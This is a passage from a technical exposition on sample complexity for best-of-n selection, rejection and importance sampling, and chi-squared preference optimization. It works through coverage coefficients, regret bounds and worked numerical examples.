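| Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$ | $\alpha(w^{\alpha-1}-1)$ | $e^{D_\alpha}\,\varepsilon^{-1/(\alpha-1)}$ |

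As $\alpha$ grows, the dependence on $\varepsilon$ in the last row disappears and the expression tends to $C_\infty$, as in ordinary rejection sampling.

The upper bound comes from choosing where to truncate. Because $f$ is convex, $f(w)/w$ never decreases once $w$ is above 1, so every response with $w > M$ satisfies $w \le f(w)\,M/f(M)$. Averaging over the base model gives

$$\Pr_{\pi^*}[w > M] \;\le\; \frac{M\,D_f}{f(M)} \;\le\; \frac{2D_f}{f'(M/2)}$$

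for $M \ge 2$. Block and Polyanskiy choose $M$ to make the right-hand side $\varepsilon/2$, then run rejection sampling on what remains. For the chi-squared coefficient, the argument is just Markov's inequality. If $w$ averages $C$ over the comparator's responses, it can exceed $M$ for at most a fraction $C/M$ of them. KL limits the average of $\log w$, so the corresponding fraction is roughly $\mathrm{KL}/\log M$. To make that as small as $\varepsilon$, $\log M$ has to be about $\mathrm{KL}/\varepsilon$, and the exponential appears.

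If $f'$ is bounded, no number of draws is guaranteed to be enough. Under total variation, for example, a comparator at distance 0.01 from the base model may give 1% of its probability to responses that the base model never produces.

For the matching lower bound, Block and Polyanskiy use a comparator that gives probability $2\varepsilon$ to a set whose base-model probability is only $\varepsilon/N$. The ratio on this set is $2N$, and

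$$E_N = 2\varepsilon - N\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{N} = \varepsilon.$$

So $N$ draws cannot bring the error below $\varepsilon$. The divergence of this pair is at most $2\varepsilon f'(2N) + f(1/2)$. If $\varepsilon \le 1/4$ and the limit on $D_f$ is at least $2f(1/2)$, such a comparator therefore exists within that limit for every $N$ up to about $\tfrac12(f')^{-1}(D_f/2\varepsilon)$.

This comparator changes with $N$, which leaves open whether each fixed comparator eventually becomes easy to match. For any $\zeta > 0$ and any $f$ that satisfies a mild growth condition, Block and Polyanskiy therefore construct a single comparator whose error, for all large enough $N$, is at least a constant times $(D_f/f'(N))^{1+\zeta}$. With $\zeta$ close to zero, this nearly matches the upper bound.

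### The rare-set example

The rare-set comparator, with probability 0.01 on a set of base-model probability $10^{-8}$, has the same form as the one in this lower bound. Its excess-ratio divergence is

$$E_M = 0.01 - 10^{-8}M$$

for $M$ between 1 and a million. An error of $\varepsilon = 0.005$ therefore requires at least 500,000 draws.

A simple rule almost achieves this. It returns a rare response if the batch contains one, and any draw otherwise. Its probability of returning a rare response is $1-(1-10^{-8})^N$, which reaches 0.005 at about 501,000 draws. The next table compares the number of draws this rule needs with the three formulas, leaving out their constants.

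| Error $\varepsilon$ | Draws needed | $C/\varepsilon$ | $C_\infty\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\exp(\mathrm{KL}/\varepsilon)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | $1.0\times10^6$ | $4.6\times10^6$ | $3.7\times10^5$ |
| 0.005 | $5.0\times10^5$ | $2.0\times10^6$ | $5.3\times10^6$ | $1.4\times10^{11}$ |
| 0.001 | $9.0\times10^5$ | $1.0\times10^7$ | $6.9\times10^6$ | $5\times10^{55}$ |

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ a single draw is enough, because the base model is already that close to the comparator. At $\varepsilon = 0.005$ the chi-squared formula gives a threshold four times too high, entirely because of its constant factor. Since $w - M \le w^2/(4M)$ for every $w$, the excess-ratio divergence is at most $C/(4M)$, so a threshold of $C/(4\varepsilon)$ always suffices. Here that is 500,050, close to the required 500,000, because the inequality is an equality at $w = 2M$ and the rare set's ratio of a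 million is twice the required threshold.

At $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the uniform formula is the better of the two, even though $C$ is a hundred times smaller than $C_\infty$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, $C/\varepsilon$ keeps growing, but the actual number of draws levels off at about a million, where the rule reproduces the comparator exactly. Huang, Block and colleagues therefore bound $M_\varepsilon$ by the smaller of $C_\infty$ and $C/\varepsilon$. The KL formula is useless for errors much below 0.01.

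### When a lower bound is tighter

The choice of coefficient matters when a theorem covers every comparator whose coefficient is within some limit, but it does not change how many draws a particular comparator requires. Because $\mathrm{KL} \le \log C \le \log C_\infty$, every comparator with $C_\infty \le c$ also has $C \le c$, and every comparator with $C \le c$ also has $\mathrm{KL} \le \log c$. Limiting $C_\infty$ to $c$ therefore admits the fewest comparators and limiting KL to $\log c$ admits the most, and the worst case can only get harder as the set grows.

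Lower bounds in terms of the chi-squared coefficient are tighter in the sense that, at the same numerical value, they can require more samples than lower bounds in terms of the uniform coefficient. The following comparators show how large the difference is when $c = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

| Limit | A hard comparator within the limit | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| $C_\infty \le 100$ | Base model restricted to an event of probability 0.01 | 460 |
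| $C \le 100$ | Probability 0.02 on a set of base-model probability $4\times10^{-6}$ | 2,500 |
| $\mathrm{KL} \le \log 100 = 4.6$ nats | Probability 0.02 on a set of base-model probability about $10^{-102}$ | $10^{100}$ |

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the worst-case number of samples grows logarithmically in $1/\varepsilon$ when $C_\infty \le c$, linearly when $C \le c$, and exponentially under a KL bound.

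An analysis based on uniform coverage therefore hides the sample count's polynomial dependence on $1/\varepsilon$ inside the coefficient. The comparator in the second row has a largest ratio of about 5,000, so a theorem that assumes $C_\infty \le 100$ does not apply to it. KL alone does not rule out comparators that would take an infeasible number of samples to match.

A single hard example, by contrast, is most convincing when $C_\infty$ is small, because $C$ and KL are then small too, and its difficulty can't be due to a few extreme density ratios.

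### Regret when the chi-squared coefficient is nearly constant

Low regret does not require matching the comparator's whole distribution, since an algorithm might miss the comparator's rarest responses and still earn as much reward. Huang, Block and colleagues show that an algorithm cannot rely on this in general, because the responses it misses may be the valuable ones.

A simplified version of their construction shows how this works. Number the responses $1, 2, 3, \dots$ and let

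$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(i) = 3\cdot 4^{-i}, \qquad \pi^*(i) = 2^{-i} \ \text{ for } i \le I, \qquad \pi^*(i) = 2^I\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(i) \ \text{ for } i > I.$$

The density ratio doubles with each response up to number $I$ and then stays at $2^I$. The coefficients work out to

$$C_\infty = 2^I, \qquad C = 1 + \frac I3.$$

With $I = 20$, $C_\infty$ is about a million, $C$ is 7.7 and KL is 0.29 nats. Unlike the rare-set comparator, this one has ratios at every scale, and no single group of responses dominates $C$.

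For any $k \le I$, the comparator gives a response numbered above $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$, and the base model does so with probability $4^{-k}$. Suppose that these responses have a true reward of 1, all others have a true reward of 0, and the learned reward is exact. If $2^k = 2N$, the comparator's expected reward is $1/(2N)$. An algorithm that returns one of its $N$ draws has an expected reward of at most $N\cdot4^{-k} = 1/(4N)$, so its regret is at least $1/(4N)$. With 1,024 draws, the regret is at least 0.00024. If the uniform coefficient had been 7.7, 100 draws would have reproduced the comparator to within about two parts in a million.

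Huang, Block and colleagues' theorem combines this with an imperfect reward model. For any $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ up to $1/4$ and any $N$ up to about $1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, there is a problem with rewards between 0 and 1 in which the regret is of order $1/N$, up to logarithms. In these problems, the comparator's chi-squared coefficient grows only logarithmically in $1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. The proof covers every algorithm that returns one of its draws, however it uses the learned rewards and the base model's probabilities.

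The reward model's errors limit how large $N$ can usefully be. No algorithm can avoid a regret of $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, up to a constant, which is close to $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ when $C$ is nearly constant. Reaching that level takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ draws, so a better reward model lowers the attainable regret but requires more draws to reach it. If $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the requirement rises from roughly a hundred draws to roughly a thousand. Under uniform coverage, it would rise only by a small constant factor, because it depends on $\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})$.

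### Estimating an average

Importance sampling uses the same draws and density ratios for a different purpose. It estimates the average of some function $g$ over the comparator's responses by

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N w(y_i)\,g(y_i), \qquad y_i \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}.$$

Here KL often gives the right number of draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that with $N = \exp(\mathrm{KL}+t)$ draws the expected absolute error is at most

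$$\|g\|\left(e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{\Pr_{\pi^*}\!\big[\log w > \mathrm{KL} + t/2\big]}\right),$$

where $\|g\|$ is the root mean square of $g$ under the comparator. With only $\exp(\mathrm{KL}-t)$ draws, the method is likely to fail even for the constant function $g = 1$, provided that $\log w$ is rarely much below its average. If $\log w$ is concentrated around its average, about $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ draws are therefore both necessary and sufficient.

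$\log w$ often concentrates around its mean when the ratio $w$ is a product of many independent factors. For example, suppose the base is 1,000 flips of a fair coin and the target is 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. KL is 131 nats, and $\log w$ has a standard deviation of 15. The logarithm of the chi-squared coefficient is 223, so a sample size based on the variance of the estimate would be about $e^{92}$ times larger than one based on KL. Chatterjee and Diaconis use binomial distributions to make the same point.

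This is consistent with the figure of $\exp(\mathrm{KL}/\varepsilon)$ samples for matching a policy, which allows for comparators whose log ratio is usually near zero and occasionally huge. If $\log w$ is concentrated, selection also takes about $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ draws, since $E_M \le \mathrm{Cov}_M$ and the coverage profile is small once $\log M$ is well above KL. Responses of moderate length fall in between. In the earlier example of 200 independent tokens, $\log w$ is roughly normal with mean 4.9 and standard deviation 3.1. Solving $E_M = 0.05$ gives a threshold of about 10,000, which is far above $\exp(\mathrm{KL}) \approx 130$ and far below $\exp(\mathrm{KL}/\varepsilon)$, which exceeds $10^{42}$.

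The theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis doesn't decide what happens when $\log N$ is within the normal fluctuations of $\log w$ around KL. In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) settle this case with an exact condition for the ratio of the estimate to the true value to converge to 1 over a sequence of problems in which the distributions may change as $N$ grows. For $g = 1$, the ratio converges to 1 if and only if $w/N$ tends to zero in probability over the target's responses, which means that the coverage profile $\mathrm{Cov}_{\delta N}$ tends to zero for every fixed $\delta > 0$. KL alone does not determine whether this holds, but they show that it is enough for $\log N$ to grow faster than KL, without any assumption about concentration.

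Even so, selecting a response and estimating an average are different tasks, as the rare-set comparator shows. With a million draws, the selection rule from before returns a rare response in 1% of runs, just as the comparator does. Importance sampling uses the same million draws to estimate the comparator's probability of returning a rare response, which is 0.01. In 99% of runs, it finds no rare response and estimates the probability as 0. In nearly all the others, it finds one, gives it a weight of $10^6/10^6$, and estimates the probability as 1.

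Selection only has to produce the right frequencies over many runs, so most runs can miss the rare set, but an estimate has to be accurate in a single run. Each batch must therefore contain several rare responses, which takes several hundred million draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem for estimating the probability of a rare event, which replaces KL with the divergence of the comparator conditioned on the event. In this example the conditioned comparator has a constant ratio of $10^8$, so the estimate needs at least on the order of $10^8$ draws.

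Even with perfect coverage, estimation requires averaging out noise. If the comparator is the base model itself, one draw matches its distribution exactly, but estimating the average of a bounded function to within $\varepsilon$ generally takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ draws.

The coefficient that determines how many samples importance sampling needs depends on the functions being estimated and the kind of accuracy required. For bounded functions, the variance with $N$ samples is at most of order $C/N$, as in off-policy evaluation. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) derives both sufficient and necessary sample sizes from the chi-squared divergence. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) considers several classes of functions and finds that one of them requires about $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ samples when $C$ is infinite but KL is finite.

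### Sharpening and exploration

Similar lower bounds hold for methods that have no fixed reward model to start from. Huang, Block and other colleagues study one in *Self-Improvement in Language Models: The Sharpening Mechanism* (2024), where a model serves as its own judge. The model's own log-probability acts as the reward, and the aim is to train it to give its most likely response $y^*(x)$ reliably. This can be worthwhile because finding the most likely long response is hard even for a model that can easily compute the probability of any response it is shown. Their coverage coefficient is

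$$\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

an average over prompts. It is the chi-squared coefficient $C$ of the policy that always gives the most likely response. They prove that in the worst case the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to this coefficient, up to logarithms. The uniform coefficient of the same policy would be set by the single worst prompt.

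Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, 2025) study exploration, where the learner can query the true reward of responses it tries. They measure coverage by the uniform coefficient, the largest density ratio over complete responses. For a class of policies with a simple linear structure, they show that a learner can succeed with few reward queries even when coverage is poor. But if the learner can access the base model only by sampling from it, its running time must still grow with the coefficient.

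A learner may need only a few feedback queries but many samples from the base model. Suppose it has worked out from a few queries which features a good response has, and only one response, with base-model probability $p$, has them. The learner needs no more feedback, but it still has to draw about $1/p$ responses before that one appears. Both coefficients equal $1/p$ for the policy that always gives this response.

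Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi also show that, under further assumptions about the policy class, exploring token by token replaces the ratio for complete responses with a ratio for individual tokens. For long responses, the ratio for individual tokens can be exponentially smaller, because token ratios multiply over the response.

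## Best-of-n under average and uniform coverage

Best-of-n can lose reward in two ways. The batch of $N$ draws may contain nothing as good as the comparator's responses, or it may contain a bad response to which the reward model gives the highest score. A larger batch makes the first failure less likely but the second more likely. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, if we know only the chi-squared coefficient $C$, the best choice of $N$ gives regret of order $(C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2)^{1/3}$, up to logarithms. This is well above $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, which no algorithm can beat in the worst case. If the largest density ratio is at most $C_\infty$, best-of-n achieves regret of order $\sqrt{C_\infty}\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, again up to logarithms.

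### Where the two terms come from

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\pi_N$ be the distribution of best-of-n's output. The proof compares $\pi_N$ with truncated rejection sampling, applied to the same $N$ draws with some threshold $M$. Nobody could run that procedure in practice, because it uses the comparator's density ratios, but its output distribution $\pi_R$ is a useful intermediate step:

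$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_N) = \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_R)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_R}[r^*-\hat r] + \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_R}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_N}[\hat r]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_N}[\hat r - r^*].$$

- The difference $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_R)$ is the cost of imitating the comparator imperfectly. It is at most $E_M + \exp(-N(1-E_M)/M)$, the bound for truncated rejection sampling.
- The average of $r^*-\hat r$ under $\pi_R$ is large only if the reward model underrates the comparator's responses. Since $\pi_R$ is close to a trimmed comparator, Cauchy–Schwarz limits this average to about $2\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$.
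- The difference in learned reward is zero or negative. Rejection sampling returns some response from the batch, and best-of-n returns the one with the highest learned reward.
- The average of $\hat r - r^*$ under $\pi_N$ is the cost of overoptimization, and it is at most $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$.

Best-of-n makes no response more than $N$ times as likely as the base model does, so the chi-squared coefficient of its output is at most $N$. The last bound then follows from Cauchy–Schwarz.

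It remains to choose $M$. By Markov's inequality $E_M \le C/M$, and $M = N/\log(4/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2)$ makes the exponential term smaller than $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. Up to constants, and as long as $N$ is at least of order $C\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})$, this gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_N) \;\lesssim\; \frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})}{N} + \sqrt{N\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}.$$

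The two terms are equal when

$$N = \left(\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})}{\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}}\right)^{2/3}, \qquad\text{and each is then}\qquad \big(C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})\big)^{1/3}.$$

Because of the cube root, this bound shrinks more slowly than $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ as the reward model improves. If $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$ is inversely proportional to the number of labelled comparisons, halving this bound takes about eight times as many comparisons, while halving $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ takes four times as many.

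### Uniform coverage

If no density ratio exceeds $C_\infty$, setting $M = C_\infty$ makes $E_M$ zero, because there is nothing to trim. For $N \ge C_\infty$ the bound becomes

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_N) \;\lesssim\; \exp(-N/C_\infty) + \sqrt{N\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}.$$

Under uniform coverage, the chance of a miss falls exponentially in $N$. Setting $N = C_\infty\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})$ reduces it to $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ and gives regret of order $\sqrt{C_\infty\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})}$. This matches the lower bound for problems with uniform coverage up to the logarithmic factor.

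Take $C = 10$, $C_\infty = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.01$, and leave out the constants. The terms then depend on $N$ as follows.

| $N$ | Missing good responses, from $C$ | Missing good responses, from $C_\infty$ | Overoptimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 280 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 4,600 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.68 |

The chi-squared bound is smallest at about 280 draws, where it is 0.17. The uniform bound is 0.68 at its prescribed 4,600 draws, because its exponential term becomes small only after overoptimization is severe. The general lower limit scales as $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, which is 0.03 here.

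These figures show how the bounds scale and do not predict actual regret. With the constants from the proof, the chi-squared guarantee is about 0.49 at 770 draws.

The uniform bound is smaller than the average-coverage bound when $C_\infty^3\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}) < C^2$. With $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.01$, this holds when $C_\infty$ is below about 60. For a fixed pair of policies, the uniform bound is always smaller once the reward model is accurate enough, because it shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, while the average-coverage bound shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^{2/3}$. With $C = 10$ and $C_\infty = 1{,}000$, the two bounds are equal near $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.0001$.

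| $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ | Chi-squared bound | Uniform bound | $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.083 | 0.003 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0097 | 0.0096 | 0.0003 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0023 | 0.0011 | 0.00003 |

For language models, $C_\infty$ may be more than a hundred times larger than $C$. Huang, Block and colleagues point out that softmax policies can have an exponentially large $C_\infty$ while $C$ stays nearly constant. Sriraman and Block also think the largest ratio is unlikely to be bounded for reasonable comparators when responses are long, unless rewards are binary.

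### Problems on which best-of-n does this badly

A more careful proof could not remove the overoptimization term. Suppose that a developer draws $N$ responses, with $N$ at most $1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$, from a base model with only three:

| Response | Base-model probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | $1/2$ | 1 | $1-\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ |
| Overrated | $1/(2N)$ | $1-\sqrt N\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ | 1 |
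| Ordinary | the rest | 0 | 0 |

The mean squared error is exactly $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$, half from the good response and half from the overrated one. At least 39% of batches contain the overrated response. In those batches, best-of-n returns it and loses $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ compared with always returning the good response. With $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.01$ and 2,500 draws, the regret is about 0.2, even though half of the base model's responses are perfect and coverage is very good, with $C = C_\infty = 2$.

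Ten draws from the same base model would give a regret of only about 0.002. The example sets the overrated response's probability at 1 in 5,000 because the developer uses 2,500 draws, and a different $N$ needs a different bad example. On any fixed problem, the regret stops growing once best-of-n returns the top-scoring response nearly every time.

Huang, Block and colleagues also show that no choice of $N$ guarantees a regret below order $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^{2/3}$, even when $C$ is constant up to logarithms. They use the pair of policies from the earlier example with ratios at every scale, where the base model gives response number $i$ a probability of $3\cdot4^{-i}$ and the comparator gives it $2^{-i}$ up to some large $i$. The rewards depend on the size of the batch:

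- If $N$ is below about $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^{-2/3}$, only responses too rare for the batch are valuable. Any algorithm that returns one of its draws then has regret of order $1/N$, which is at least $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^{2/3}$.
- If $N$ is larger, the reward model gives its highest score to a response with a base-model probability between $3/N$ and $12/N$. Best-of-n returns this response in about 95% of batches or more, and its true reward is lower than the comparator's average by an amount of order $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. This is again at least $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^{2/3}$.

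Both cases have the same base model and comparator, so a developer who knew both policies exactly still could not pick a safe $N$. However, the theorem fixes $N$ before the rewards. It rules out any formula for $N$ based on coverage and average error, but a developer who can check true rewards on the specific problem might find a better value.

In experiments, large batches reduce accuracy in some settings but not others. When the small reward model OASST selected answers to GSM8K problems, accuracy rose with $N$ and then fell. With Mistral-7B as the base model, Huang, Block and colleagues also found that accuracy kept rising for some combinations of task and reward model. Hsu and colleagues relate the difference to the distribution of learned rewards. In their analysis, best-of-n is preferable when very few base-model responses score near the maximum, and a more cautious rule is preferable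 when many do, because even mild selection then gets close to the top score and stronger selection mostly adds distortion.

A stronger assumption about the reward model would also limit the damage from overoptimization. If no response has an error above $\varepsilon_{\max}$, the loss is at most $\varepsilon_{\max}$ however large the batch is. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses a family of error measures that runs from the mean squared error to the square of the largest error, and its regret bound for best-of-n stays finite as $N$ grows. With $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon_{\max} = 0.1$, the cap takes effect at 100 draws. However, samples from the base model cannot establish $\varepsilon_{\max}$.

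### Why one parameter is not enough

In best-of-n, $N$ is both the search budget and the only limit on how far the output can move from the base model. These roles require very different values of $N$. In the example with $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.01$, a regret near 0.03 would require about 1,460 draws to make the first term that small, but no more than 10 to keep overoptimization at 0.03.

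$N$ is also a crude limit, because best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. For large $N$, it returns one of the top $1/N$ of base-model responses, ranked by learned reward, 63% of the time, whether those responses score far above the rest or lead by much less than the reward model's typical error. A method that searches widely without always taking the top score can avoid the conflict. Huang, Block and colleagues close the gap to $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ by adding a separate parameter for the strength of a chi-squared penalty.

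### Right-or-wrong rewards

On tasks graded only right or wrong, the natural comparator is the base model conditioned on a correct answer. For one prompt, this gives $C = C_\infty = 1/p$, where $p$ is the pass rate, so the uniform bound applies with the smaller coefficient. With $p = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.01$, the uniform bound requires 46 draws and gives 0.07, compared with 0.17 from the chi-squared bound and a lower-limit scale of 0.03. The uniform bound exceeds the lower-limit scale only by the square root of a logarithm.

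A direct argument gives a still better result. If the true reward is 0 or 1, best-of-n can return a wrong answer only if the batch contains no right answer, or contains a response whose learned reward is off by at least ½. By Markov's inequality, a single draw is off by that much with probability at most $4\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$. Hence

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_N) \;\le\; (1-p)^N + 4N\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2.$$

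For $p = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.01$, 53 draws give a regret of at most 0.025, including all constants. For $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.001$, 97 draws give a regret of at most 0.0004, well below $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.003$. This is consistent with the general lower bound, because good responses in that bound's hard instances have a true reward so small that the reward model can miss it completely, while a reward of exactly 1 is much harder to miss.

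However, an $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ of 0.01 is hard to achieve on a right-or-wrong task. At 0.3, the inequality guarantees nothing, and best-of-n can be less accurate than the base model, as it was with OASST.

In the main experiments of Huang, Block and colleagues, best-of-n was often statistically indistinguishable from their penalized method. They suspect this is because all of these experiments graded answers as right or wrong. They expect a larger difference if graders also judged whether proofs were correct, where $C_\infty$ should be much larger than $C$. Sriraman and Block instead attribute the gap between theory and practice partly to the choice of objective, and show that tuned best-of-n is optimal for win rate.

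Even with binary rewards, the two coefficients can differ for some comparators. If a policy is right only 1% of the time on a prompt where the base model is almost never right, its $C_\infty$ can be far above its $C$.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

The density ratio of best-of-n has a simple form when no two responses have the same score. Let $u$ be the fraction of base-model samples that score no higher than a given response. For a single draw $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of $N$ draws it has density $N u^{N-1}$. This density is also the ratio between the two policies, so

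$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}, \qquad C = \int_0^1 N^2u^{2N-2}\,du = \frac{N^2}{2N-1}.$$

The calculation treats $u$ as continuous, which is not exact when there are finitely many responses. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL formula, which many earlier papers had used as an equality, is an upper bound. For example, if the base model has two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, while the formula gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 draws and grows without limit as the number of draws increases.

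The formula is accurate when a batch is unlikely to contain the same response twice. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula's value is too high by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. For 1,000 draws and $\delta = 10^{-9}$, that is 0.002 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to other divergences and to rewards with ties. The chi-squared divergence is at most $(N-1)^2/(2N-1)$, so $C$ is at most about $N/2$. This tightens the overoptimization term by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

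| $N$ | Largest KL (nats) | Largest $C$ | Largest average error for $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 50 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 500 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5,000 | 0.71 |

Each tenfold increase in $N$ adds only about 2.3 nats to the KL divergence, but it more than triples the average error that the reward model could have on best-of-n's output. This possible error doubles with every additional 1.4 nats, so the possible loss can go from negligible to most of the reward range while KL rises slowly and steadily.

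The KL divergence also does not show which responses gained probability. In the three-response example with 2,500 draws, best-of-n has a true KL of 3.1 nats, less than half of what the formula gives, and a regret of 0.2. Restricting a base model to an event of probability 0.045 also gives a KL of 3.1 nats. With the same $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ of 0.01, the average reward error under that restricted policy cannot exceed 0.05, because its density ratio is 22 on every response it gives, whereas best-of-n's ratio on the overrated response is almost 2,000.

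## Chi-squared preference optimization

Unlike best-of-n, policy training can explicitly penalize moving away from the base model. If the penalty is proportional to the chi-squared coefficient, the regret depends only on how well the base model covers the comparator. Huang, Zhan and colleagues, who first posted this result in July 2024, built the penalty into a training method called chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), which differs from DPO by one line of code.

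### Why this penalty matches the uncertainty

Suppose that a developer has a learned reward $\hat r$ and is considering a policy $\pi$ with chi-squared coefficient $C_\pi$. By the transfer inequality, $\hat r$ may overrate this policy's average response by as much as $\sqrt{C_\pi}\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. A pessimistic learner would subtract that amount. For any $\beta > 0$,

$$\sqrt{C_\pi}\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,C_\pi + \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}{2\beta},$$

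because the right side minus the left is half of a square. The true reward of every policy therefore satisfies

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \frac{\beta}{2}\,C_\pi - \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}{2\beta}.$$

The last term is the same for all policies. Maximizing the learned reward minus $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$ thus maximizes a valid lower bound on the true reward, as pessimism requires. (The ½ keeps $\beta$ the same as in the paper, where the divergence itself contains the factor.) Comparing the output with a comparator of coefficient $C$ gives

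$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \sqrt C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,C + \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}{2\beta}.$$

With $\beta = \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}/\sqrt C$ the total is $2\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, which is optimal up to a constant factor.

A KL penalty can't do the same job, because any single weight on KL is too small to cover the reward error of some policies or far larger than others need. With $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 10^{-4}$, the rare-set comparator has a KL of 0.128 nats and an average reward error that can reach 0.01, so the penalty needs a weight of at least 0.078 per nat to cover that error. The base model restricted to an event of probability $e^{-5}$ has a KL of 5 nats, so the same weight lowers its score by 0.39, although its average reward error cannot exceed 0.0012.

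### From the penalty to a loss function

The policy that maximizes $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$ has density ratio

$$w(y) = \max\!\left(\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta},\, 0\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. One could fit a reward model and then search for this policy with PPO, but DPO's shortcut of recovering the reward from the policy breaks down here. Every response with a learned reward below $\lambda$ gets a probability of exactly zero, so the policy contains no information about which of two such responses is better.

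Huang, Zhan and colleagues repair this by adding a KL penalty with the same $\beta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The derivative of the KL term is infinite at zero probability, so the best policy gives every response of the base model some probability. It satisfies

$$\hat r(y) = \beta\,\big(w(y) + \log w(y)\big) + \text{a constant for the prompt}.$$

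As in DPO, the constant cancels from reward differences. Substituting them into the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives the χPO objective, a sum over labelled pairs of

$$\log\sigma\!\left(\mathrm{clip}\left[\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}\right) - \beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)\right]\right), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z.$$

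The clip restricts the difference to $[-2R_{\max}, 2R_{\max}]$. Removing the clip and setting $\phi(z) = \log z$ gives DPO. The KL term is needed only to make the substitution possible, and the theory works equally well if its weight is a small fraction of $\beta$. *SquareχPO* (2025) builds on the same loss to handle private and noisy preference labels.

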